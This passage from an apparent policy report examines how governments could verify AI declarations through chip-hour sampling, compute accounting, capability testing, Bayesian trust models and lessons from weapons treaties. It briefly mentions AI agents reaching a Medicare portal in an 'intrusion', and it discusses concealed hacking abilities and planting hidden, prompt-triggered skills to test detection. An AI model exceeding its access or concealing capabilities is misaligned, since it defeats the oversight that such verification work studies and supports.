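For a bigger industry, officials could pick 200 *chip-hours* (one chip's work for one hour) at random from each company's records and ask for evidence of what the chip was doing in each. A hidden run would take up at least 1.5 per cent of the chip-hours at any company no larger than the one in the example, if its chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed or less. The sample would have about a 95 per cent chance of including such a run. The government could sign: "We checked 200 chip-hours at each company and found no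 such training. If the records were complete and we could recognise a false one, we had about a 95 per cent chance of finding it." If officials recognised false records only half the time, the chance would fall below 80 per cent.

With full access, inspectors could count the chips and use compute accounting to explain nearly all of the chips' time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version of this accounting in which the company could prove what its jobs were without revealing their contents. At full speed, Colossus 2 could do 10²⁶ operations in less than 0.6 per cent of the quarter, so the unexplained share of its time would have to be smaller than that. Inspectors would also have to repeat some of the jobs, because a company could declare that a 40-minute job took an hour and use the other 20 minutes for training. Scher and Thiergart point out that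 this would fail on groups of chips with slowed outside connections, because those chips could not join a large run.

If the inspectors succeeded, the government could sign: "In our opinion, no such training took place at any site known to us. We accounted for 99.5 per cent of the chips' time, and the rest was too little for such a run." The weak point is "known to us", because accounting for chips' time solves the problem of hidden use of declared chips but not that of hidden clusters, which Baker and colleagues treat separately. A hidden site could reach the threshold in a quarter with about 6,400 chips of the kind used in Colossus 2. They would fill about 90 racks and need roughly 14 MW, far less than the sites Epoch AI concentrates on finding.

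In the strongest statement, a government would invite the other state to check: "We have given you the hashes of every job on the chips listed in the annex. Your staff may choose any of these jobs and repeat it in our joint facility." The facility could be the jointly supervised data centre that Harack proposes. It would also keep the inspecting state's tests secret from the company, which could otherwise prepare for them.

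Experts disagree on whether such a system is possible. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, estimates for developing chip-based checks good enough for use between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even a working system would cover only the chips in the annex, so a government with the best evidence available would still have to sign a narrower statement than the one it started with.

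### Claims about what models can do

A single success is enough to show that a particular model can do something, and better access adds only detail. Each step up in access strengthens the evidence that no model in a country can do it, but never makes that certain. The table uses The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, as the test.

| Basis | "This model can finish The Last Ones" | "No model in our country can finish it" |
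|---|---|---|
| Relayed claim | "Its developer reports that it did." | "The developers that we asked report that none of their models did." |
| Document review | "We read the log of a complete attack." | "We saw no complete attack in the logs that they gave us." |
| Tests or samples | "It finished in 3 of our 10 attempts." | "None of the models that we tested finished in 50 attempts each." |
| Full access | "We know exactly which weights did it." | "None of the models that we found on the companies' servers finished, even after we fine-tuned them." |
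| Reproducible result | "Run this file in this test network." | No honest statement covers every model. |

For each model tested, the 50 failures would show with 95 per cent confidence that its chance of success was below about 6 per cent per attempt under the test conditions.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) may be the clearest official example of grading a company's own claim. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the open-weight model on 16 June 2026 and called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. It also placed the model's ability roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The assessment quotes both claims and comments on them.

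CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the strongest open-weight model for coding, if coding includes hacking, but it disagreed with Z.ai's comparison with Anthropic. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, well below even the older Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its own setup. It also noted where Z.ai had published no results, such as on hacking and the model's safeguards.

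The summary gives no percentage for "probably", so a Chinese reader cannot tell whether it means 60 or 95 per cent. The scores do have error bars. In its later assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI warned that the margin of error for the model's overall hacking ability was wider than for other models because the estimate rested on a single benchmark. A government could give the same kind of warning about any figure in a declaration.

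Z.ai's published weights made this possible without the company's help. No government appears to have published a similar grading of a company's claims about its chips or training runs.

### How assurance wears off

Officials assess a particular version of a model on a particular date, but developers change their models constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

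Even a statement about an unchanged file can mislead if someone gives the model new tools or fine-tunes a copy. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight biology models whose developers had filtered the training data for safety. The filtering was effective, but its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A statement that such a model "lacks dangerous knowledge" could be true of the published file but false of a copy fine-tuned a week later.

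Claims about past training last longer, since nobody can undo a run from November, but the evidence for them is more fragile. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could not return to them. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after nearly a year the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the uranium there, meaning that it could no longer track what it had once verified. An inspector of AI training could lose track much faster. If the monitoring equipment at Colossus 2 failed for 32 hours, an entire run of 10²⁶ operations could take place in that time.

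An expiry date would keep a government's statement from staying in force after its evidence is out of date. At the growth rate that AISI estimated in February, the best models' time horizons on its hacking tasks would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in 90 days, so a statement about a country's most capable model should probably expire within that time. The government would not have to admit a mistake when the statement lapsed. An AAL-2 audit takes at least several months, so officials could not repeat it every 90 days, but they could confirm that the hash of the weights had not changed and rerun a sample of the tests.

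Some changes should end a statement before it expires. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safeguards and how customers access it. The certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level if one of these changed materially. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not agreed how large a change in a model's ability should count as material.

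A duty to update would cover such changes, and it would go further than auditors' normal obligations. Under ISAE 3000, auditors do not have to keep checking after they sign, though they may have to act if they learn something that would have changed their report. A government that promised to update a rival would first have to learn of the change. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about its agents' access to the Medicare portal, so if Australia had made a 90-day statement on the day of the intrusion, the statement would have had only six days left when Australia found out.

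## What a rival state can conclude from a declaration

A government may tell a rival that its institute gave a model 50 attempts at an attack and that the model failed every time. If the rival believes this, it knows how hard the testers tried. But it has to judge from what it knows of the government whether officials would have said so if the model had succeeded.

### How far a declaration should change the rival's mind

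Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much this judgement matters. Suppose two governments have agreed that no company will train a model above a certain size, and one of them tells the other that its largest company has complied. Before hearing this, the rival thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the company was complying. What it should think afterwards depends on:

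- *f*, the chance that a company in violation declares itself compliant anyway
- *d*, the chance that its government's check catches the false declaration
- *g*, the chance that the government admits to the rival what it has caught

Assume for now that compliant companies always declare themselves compliant and that the check never accuses one wrongly. The rival then hears "compliant" about a violator with probability f(1 − gd). If *p* is the rival's initial belief that the company is complying, its belief after hearing the declaration is

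p / (p + (1 − p) × f(1 − gd))

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these probabilities for any government. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 companies comply and that *f*, the share of violators that declare compliance, is 0.9. All 700 compliant companies then declare compliance, as do 270 of the 300 violators. If the government passes on every declaration unchecked, 700 of the 970 are true, so a declaration raises the rival's belief that a company complies from 70 per cent to only 72.

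A government check that catches 80 per cent of the false declarations would find 216 of them. If the government admits every one it finds, 54 get through and the rival's belief in a declaration rises to 93 per cent. If it admits half, 162 get through and the belief rises to 81 per cent.

| The rival's view of the other government | Belief after hearing "compliant", starting from 70% | Starting from 30% |
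|---|---|---|
| It checks nothing | 72% | 32% |
| It catches 80% of false declarations and admits them all | 93% | 70% |
| It catches 80% and admits half | 81% | 44% |
| It catches every one and admits half | 84% | 49% |

Because the formula multiplies *g* by *d*, a government that catches 80 per cent of lies and admits half of those is no more convincing than one that catches 40 per cent and admits them all. In the example, a government that admits half would raise the rival's belief by three percentage points if it perfected its inspections, and by 12 if it convinced the rival that it would always admit the lies it caught. If the rival thinks *g* is below about 0.71, even perfect inspections cannot raise its belief to 90 per cent.

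The value of *d* has to account for violations that inspectors never examine. Sampling chip-hours might have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a hidden run at a declared site, but it cannot expose one at an undeclared site. If half of all violators would use an undeclared site, *d* is about 0.48, and even a fully candid government could raise the rival's belief only to 83 per cent.

False alarms affect accusations more than reassurances. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the training-run check wrongly rejected up to 4.4 per cent of honest runs. At that rate, the government would accuse 31 of the 700 compliant companies along with the 216 violators, so about one accusation in eight would be false. A careful government would therefore investigate before telling the rival, and the rival might mistake the delay for a cover-up.

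### Would the government admit it?

A government with a *g* of 0.5 might report every violation that companies committed on their own initiative and conceal every violation that it had ordered or welcomed. If the two kinds were equally common, the rival would be in the same position as if the government admitted half of all violations at random. Better inspections would not help the rival learn of the violations the government wanted, because the government would conceal them anyway.

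Admitting a breach could also embarrass a national champion, force the government to make concessions in a negotiation and give the rival a reason to abandon the agreement. The rival should therefore expect the government to be more candid about a minor breach by a small company than about a serious one by a company that supplies the armed forces.

A government's record of reporting violations offers some evidence of its candour. Suppose that 5 per cent of companies violate the agreement and the government's check catches 80 per cent of false declarations. After 100 declarations, the probability of having reported no violations is about 2.6 per cent for a government that always admits them and about 16 per cent for one that admits half. A record with no violations is thus six times as likely from the less candid government. China's public list of filed AI services contains only successes,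 so it does not provide this evidence.

AISI's unfavourable report on Astra is good evidence that the British institute publishes bad results, though this one concerned a foreign company. The detailed evaluations that America's CAISI has published are mostly of Chinese models. Publishing an American model's failure would do more for the US government's credibility with China.

Few officials in either capital are likely to start out 70 per cent confident that a declaration is true. On 20 November Bessent called American labs' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If an American official starts out 30 per cent confident, even the best case in the table leaves a 30 per cent chance that the declaration is false.

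### Biological weapons: returns that nobody verifies

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development and production of biological weapons since 1975. It has no inspectors, and negotiations on a protocol that might have provided them collapsed in 2001. Since 1987 its members have instead exchanged yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures. These cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Many of the facilities covered are private.

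The returns are not legally binding, and *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, a journal article, notes that no more than half of the members sent one in any year before 2021. In 2024 a record 113 states, about 60 per cent of the membership, sent one. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had sent that year's return, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025). The unit, a small secretariat, collects the returns but has no mandate to verify them.

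In August 2025 the unit's chief told member states that the returns were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and were not designed to assess compliance, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). He also described problems that could affect any exchange of information about private AI companies. Many of the officials who fill in the forms have no legal authority to demand the information they need. In 2025 states asked the unit to keep 65 per cent of the returns closed to the public, though other member states can read them.

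Few officials regularly read other countries' returns, which makes a false return less likely to be caught. At a 2024 workshop, the unit polled about 60 of the officials responsible for the returns. Of these, 7 per cent said they regularly read other countries' returns, and 29 per cent said they never did.

The Soviet Union is the hardest test of the system. Russia's delegate told the same 2025 session that his country had taken part every year since 1987. But in the late 1980s the Soviet Union was running a vast secret biological weapons programme, much of it in institutes and factories disguised as civilian drug research and production sites. Western governments learned of its scale mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. In the model's terms, the Soviet government knew about the violation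 because it was the violator, so *g* was zero and the returns should not have changed anyone's assessment.

Declaration forms can also leave out what matters to a rival. Russia has complained that states do not report their military biological work in other countries, and has proposed a new form for it. It was still pressing for this in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). An exchange about AI would face the same dispute over chips that companies rent abroad, and the side with more overseas capacity would have less reason to want a form that covers it.

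### Chemical weapons: inspectors in private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes much further, because its 193 member states must open private plants to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They compare the state's declaration with a plant's equipment and records and look for signs of chemicals the plant should not be making.

In 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW carried out 241 inspections of industrial sites. Several thousand plants are open to inspection. If there were 5,000 and inspectors chose among them evenly, each plant would have about a 5 per cent chance of a visit each year and a 39 per cent chance over ten years. In practice, inspectors visit riskier plants more often.

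| | Biological weapons returns | Chemical industry declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | 189 | 193 |
| Legal force | Politically expected, not binding | Binding |
| States that took part | 113 in 2024 | All members must |
| International inspections of industry | None | 241 in 2019 |

OPCW inspections increase the rival's confidence partly because they catch more, but also because the inspectors do not work for the government that made the declaration. If they find a discrepancy, that government cannot simply hide it. The rival has to trust the OPCW instead of that government, which is easier for most states because their own nationals work there and they help to govern it.

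Companies accept the visits partly because the OPCW protects what inspectors see. In OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), its deputy director-general called the confidentiality policy essential because the verification measures are so intrusive. Frontier AI companies would want similar protection, and their secrets are easier to carry away, since an inspector who copies a model's weights has the whole product, while one who remembers a reactor's layout has only some information useful to a competitor.

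Even chemical weapons inspections reveal little about what a state does not declare. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok family. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The OPCW's confirmation covered only declared weapons, so it could be accurate even if Russia had kept others. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another country, but no state did so in the convention's first 25 years.

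### Are unverified declarations worth having?

Supporters of exchanging information without verification point first to the contact it creates. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that dialogue could help Washington and Beijing understand the risks of AI and serve as a confidence-building measure, VOA reported. Bessent said one purpose of the dialogue was to prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Exchanging even routine annual forms would at least show officials whom to call.

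A declaration also creates a record of any false statement. If the penalty for lying is heavy, a violator may prefer to say nothing, which lowers *f*. Suppose that only half of violators dared to declare themselves compliant. A rival that began 70 per cent confident of a company's compliance could then become 82 per cent confident with no check at all. That is slightly more confident than a good check would make it if the government admitted only half of the violations it found.

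A rival state can learn little from a company's silence unless compliant companies almost always make declarations. Suppose the rival starts out 70 per cent confident that a company complies. If 60 per cent of compliant companies and half of violators made declarations, its confidence would rise to 74 per cent after a declaration and fall to 65 per cent after silence. Many states that miss a return under the Biological Weapons Convention are probably just short of staff. To make silence about AI informative, a government would have to require declarations from every large developer and publicly name those that did not respond.

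The objection is that declarations mislead people who trust them too much. A rival that understood the model would never be worse off for hearing an unchecked declaration, since it would raise its belief by only two percentage points. But if its officials assumed that the declaration had been well checked and that the government was candid, they would expect about 7 in every 100 declarations to be false, when the true figure was 28. They might then relax precautions that they would have kept without the declaration.

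A government can also deflect a rival's request for a visit by pointing to a complete set of forms, and the rival may find it awkward to insist. At the 2025 session, Switzerland argued that the returns and a verification system would reinforce each other, and suggested that states might eventually turn some of the returns into binding declarations. Russia and Iran insisted that the returns could not replace binding verification. The working group operates by consensus. By 18 August 2026, delegates had formally agreed about 90 per cent of its draft report, but the United States had raised questions about the term "legally binding" in the passages on verification. The group scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December, and a review conference in 2027 will consider what it produces.

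CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many feared. This supports the ban, but it does not show that the yearly returns helped, because for most of that time most members did not send them.

The case for unverified declarations is stronger when they contain specific figures. A rival can't check a statement like "Our companies act responsibly," but it can compare "This site holds 440,000 chips" with its own estimate now, and with an inspector's count if the two governments ever agree to inspections. Panama's delegate similarly suggested that the biological returns could provide starting points for on-site inspections.

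### Checks the rival can take part in

A rival that doubts the other government needs evidence that does not come through that government. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellites and spying, from cooperative ones, in which one state tries to demonstrate its compliance and the other examines the evidence. They compare states without verification to players in a prisoner's dilemma, who would both gain from cooperating but cannot rely on each other to do so.

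| Method | What the rival would learn | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Joint test of a model | How that model performs, and how skilful the other side's testers are | What other models, or later versions, can do |
| Reciprocal visits | How many chips a building holds and whether they are running | What the chips compute, and what is in buildings the host keeps closed |
| Tools both sides have inspected | Whether the declared computations are genuine | What happens on chips outside the system |
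| Its own evidence | Where the largest sites are, what published models can do and what insiders reveal | Most of what private models can do |

In 1988 Soviet scientists measured the force of an American nuclear test in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. They were comparing methods, because the two governments disagreed about how accurately anyone could measure an explosion from a distance. Two years later the governments brought into force a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of such tests.

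American and Chinese institutes could start by separately testing the same two open-weight models, one from each country, then comparing results and methods. Neither would have to reveal a company's secrets. If one institute consistently got much weaker performance from the models than the other, the rival state would know to discount its reports that a model "failed" at a task.

The institutes could also estimate *d* directly. Each could train some models to have a harmless hidden skill, such as solving an obscure kind of puzzle when given the right prompt, and ask the other to find out which models had it. An institute that identified eight of ten such models might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent, and that rate might be higher or lower for a real hacking ability that a company was trying to conceal. But neither government currently has any estimate of the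 other's detection rate.

Sharing test tasks risks revealing ways to attack computers. Washington and Beijing could limit the first exercise to skills with no military use, but they would then learn less about the skills that worry them. So far Bessent has spoken only of exchanging best practices. President Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but neither government had announced what these would contain or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

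After Pasechnik's defection, British and American experts visited Soviet biological sites in January 1991, and Soviet experts visited American ones that December. The British and Americans saw equipment that did not fit their hosts' explanations. In 1992 the three governments agreed to extend the visits to other non-military facilities, and Russian experts went to plants belonging to the American drug company Pfizer. The visits gradually ended in the mid-1990s, and the Western experts never got into Russia's military biological laboratories.

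This experience suggests that visitors learn both from what they see and from what their hosts refuse to show. It also shows that private companies may have to admit foreign visitors because another state demands a visit in return. Anthropic or OpenAI would probably ask Washington to keep Chinese engineers out of rooms where they could get near the model weights. Inspectors could still count racks in a sealed hall without touching a computer.

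Visits by a rival's inspectors could help even if they were unreliable. In the example, a rival that thought the other government admitted half of the violations it caught was 81 per cent confident that no violation had occurred. If its inspectors had a separate 50 per cent chance of spotting a violation and found none, its confidence would rise to 90 per cent.

Harack, Trager and colleagues think that states could verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes combines simple monitoring hardware in the data centres with a jointly supervised facility of the kind Harack describes. If the equipment detected a mismatch, both governments would see it at once, so neither would have to decide whether to tell the other. Each government would have to be confident that its engineers had found any back door the other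 had put in, so the equipment would have to be simple enough for them to take apart and inspect.

The same researchers consider an agreement to share knowledge about AI risks largely verifiable today, if the state sharing the knowledge can accept the risk that others will misuse it. They rate joint detection of computing emergencies as unverifiable now and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of effort. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing are setting up may therefore depend on each government's word for some time.

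A rival state can see large construction sites by satellite and can download and test open-weight models, without relying on the other government's honesty. Harack, Trager and colleagues think that unilateral methods can reveal the broad shape of another country's computing and power infrastructure but are of limited use for finding out what the computers do.

Modest evidence from a rival's own sources can be worth more to it than better inspections by a government it distrusts. Suppose those sources had a 30 per cent chance of noticing a violation, whatever the other government did, and had noticed nothing. The rival's confidence in the declaration would rise from 81 to 86 per cent. If the other government instead inspected perfectly but still admitted only half of what it found, that confidence would rise to 84 per cent.

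The rival can also use what it already knows to test the other government's declaration. If Washington declared the number of chips at ten sites and Beijing had good independent estimates for three of them, Beijing could check those three figures before deciding how much to trust the other seven. Washington would not know which three Beijing could check, so misstating any of the ten would be risky.
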